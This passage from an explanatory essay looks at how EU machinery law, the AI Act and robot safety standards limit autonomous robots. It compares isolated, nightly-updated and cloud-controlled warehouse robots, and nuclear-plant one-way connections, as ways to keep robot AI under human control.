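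- An autonomous mobile machine must carry out its safety functions by itself. A remote supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position.
- An autonomous mobile machine must also work in a protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both.

A "defined task" is easy to write down for a robot that moves boxes, but much harder for one meant to do whatever its owner asks. The supervision rule also limits how far a company can isolate a robot, because where remote supervision is relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must not run while its supervisory function is off. A network that reaches only an on-site control room would presumably satisfy the rule, but a robot that communicated with nobody might be illegal.

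None of these rules requires a robot to run its own model or prevents its recordings from being used to train other robots. They address harm near the machine but barely address the AI's wider reach. They also don't cover machinery specially designed for the military or police, even though some of those robots might need a limit most.

Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act overlapped confusingly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* addresses this overlap by moving the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write these additions, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Most of the AI Act will then no longer apply directly to such machines, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that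 they comply.

Technical standards supply much of the detail that laws leave out. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, covers stop functions, robots that share a space with people, and cybersecurity where it affects safety. Companies have to follow it only if a law or contract requires it. Alt and colleagues argue that existing standards take a mechanical view of safety and aim to prevent forceful collisions. Most tasks that involve contact therefore still need fences or similar equipment. The researchers also see no good technical way yet to provide the monitoring and oversight that the AI Act demands.

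### The same warehouse robot in three set-ups

Imagine a wheeled robot with one arm that takes boxes from shelves and puts them on a conveyor belt. It has the same motors, emergency stop and force limits in all three set-ups, but the rest differs:

- **Isolated:** A compressed model runs on the robot. It has no outside network and no accounts, nobody collects its recordings, and a technician installs tested updates twice a year.
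- **Periodic updates:** The model runs on the robot, which connects every night to upload recordings and receive any new version. The operator releases versions in stages.
- **Cloud-controlled:** A provider's server runs the policy and a planner that can also use the warehouse's ordering system. Physical Intelligence offers a similar kind of hosted policy, and mentions that it can update the models behind its service rapidly.

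| Premise | Isolated | Periodic updates | Cloud-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It learns only from its own experience | It learns nothing after installation, except through updates | False | False |
| 2. Its skills belong to its kind of body | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data |
| 3. Its computing happens inside it | True | True | False, except for motor control and safety |
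| 4. A change, fault or switch-off affects one machine | True of a switch-off, but copies share defects | True of a switch-off, false of updates | True of its power switch, false of the server |
| 5. Physical action and learning are slow | True of action | True of action, less so of learning | True of action, less so of learning |
| 6. It has no other ways of acting | True | Depends on its tools | False, because it can place orders |

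Even the isolated robot doesn't fit premise 1 exactly, because its initial weights may already have been trained on data from thousands of other robots. Isolation can prevent further sharing, but it doesn't remove the effects of that training. The second row is the same for all three because the choice of training data determines whether a skill can transfer between bodies.

Suppose the robots tend to leave heavy boxes too close to the edge of a shelf. With isolated robots, the maker may not hear about it until a box falls, and correcting the robots then takes days of visits. With nightly updates, the maker can find the problem in the recordings and send a correction to a tenth of the robots the next night and the rest over the following week. With cloud control, the provider can correct every robot within minutes of finishing the new version, but a mistake in that version can spread just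 as fast, and a server failure stops them all.

For this warehouse, periodic updates are probably the best compromise. The robots keep working if the connection fails, and the operator has time to notice a bad version before it reaches every robot. Isolation makes sense if the main concern is what someone outside could do with the robots, or what the model could do outside the building.

### Would competition rule out isolation?

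One objection is that companies won't pay for these limits. *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (Potts, 2026) reports Microsoft researchers' finding that moving inference off the robot can make it more efficient and more successful at tasks. A connected fleet also improves from its own mistakes, while an isolated robot improves only when someone visits to update it. If two warehouses compete on price, the one with connected robots will often win.

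But some customers need robots that work where connections are poor. In *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, Parada suggests this use for the first on-device model. These customers create a market for capable on-board models, which makes isolation cheaper for everyone else. Their demand isn't evidence that anyone wants isolation for its own sake, though, and many of them would probably connect their robots if they could.

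Nuclear power plants are a better example, because they isolate computers on purpose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity guidance describes a layered design in which the most critical systems can send data out but can't receive any from less protected networks. The guidance covers a plant's digital systems and doesn't specifically address robots, but a robot that worked on those systems would probably face similar limits.

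A one-way connection also avoids one of the main drawbacks of isolation, since engineers outside can see that a robot is developing a fault without being able to command it. This design limits what outsiders can do through the robot, but the robot's recordings could still leave the plant and help train other robots. Plants accept slower repairs and updates because a harmful command from outside could be far worse than the delay. An operator could make the same choice for robots at a power station or water plant, where even a few machines can do serious damage.
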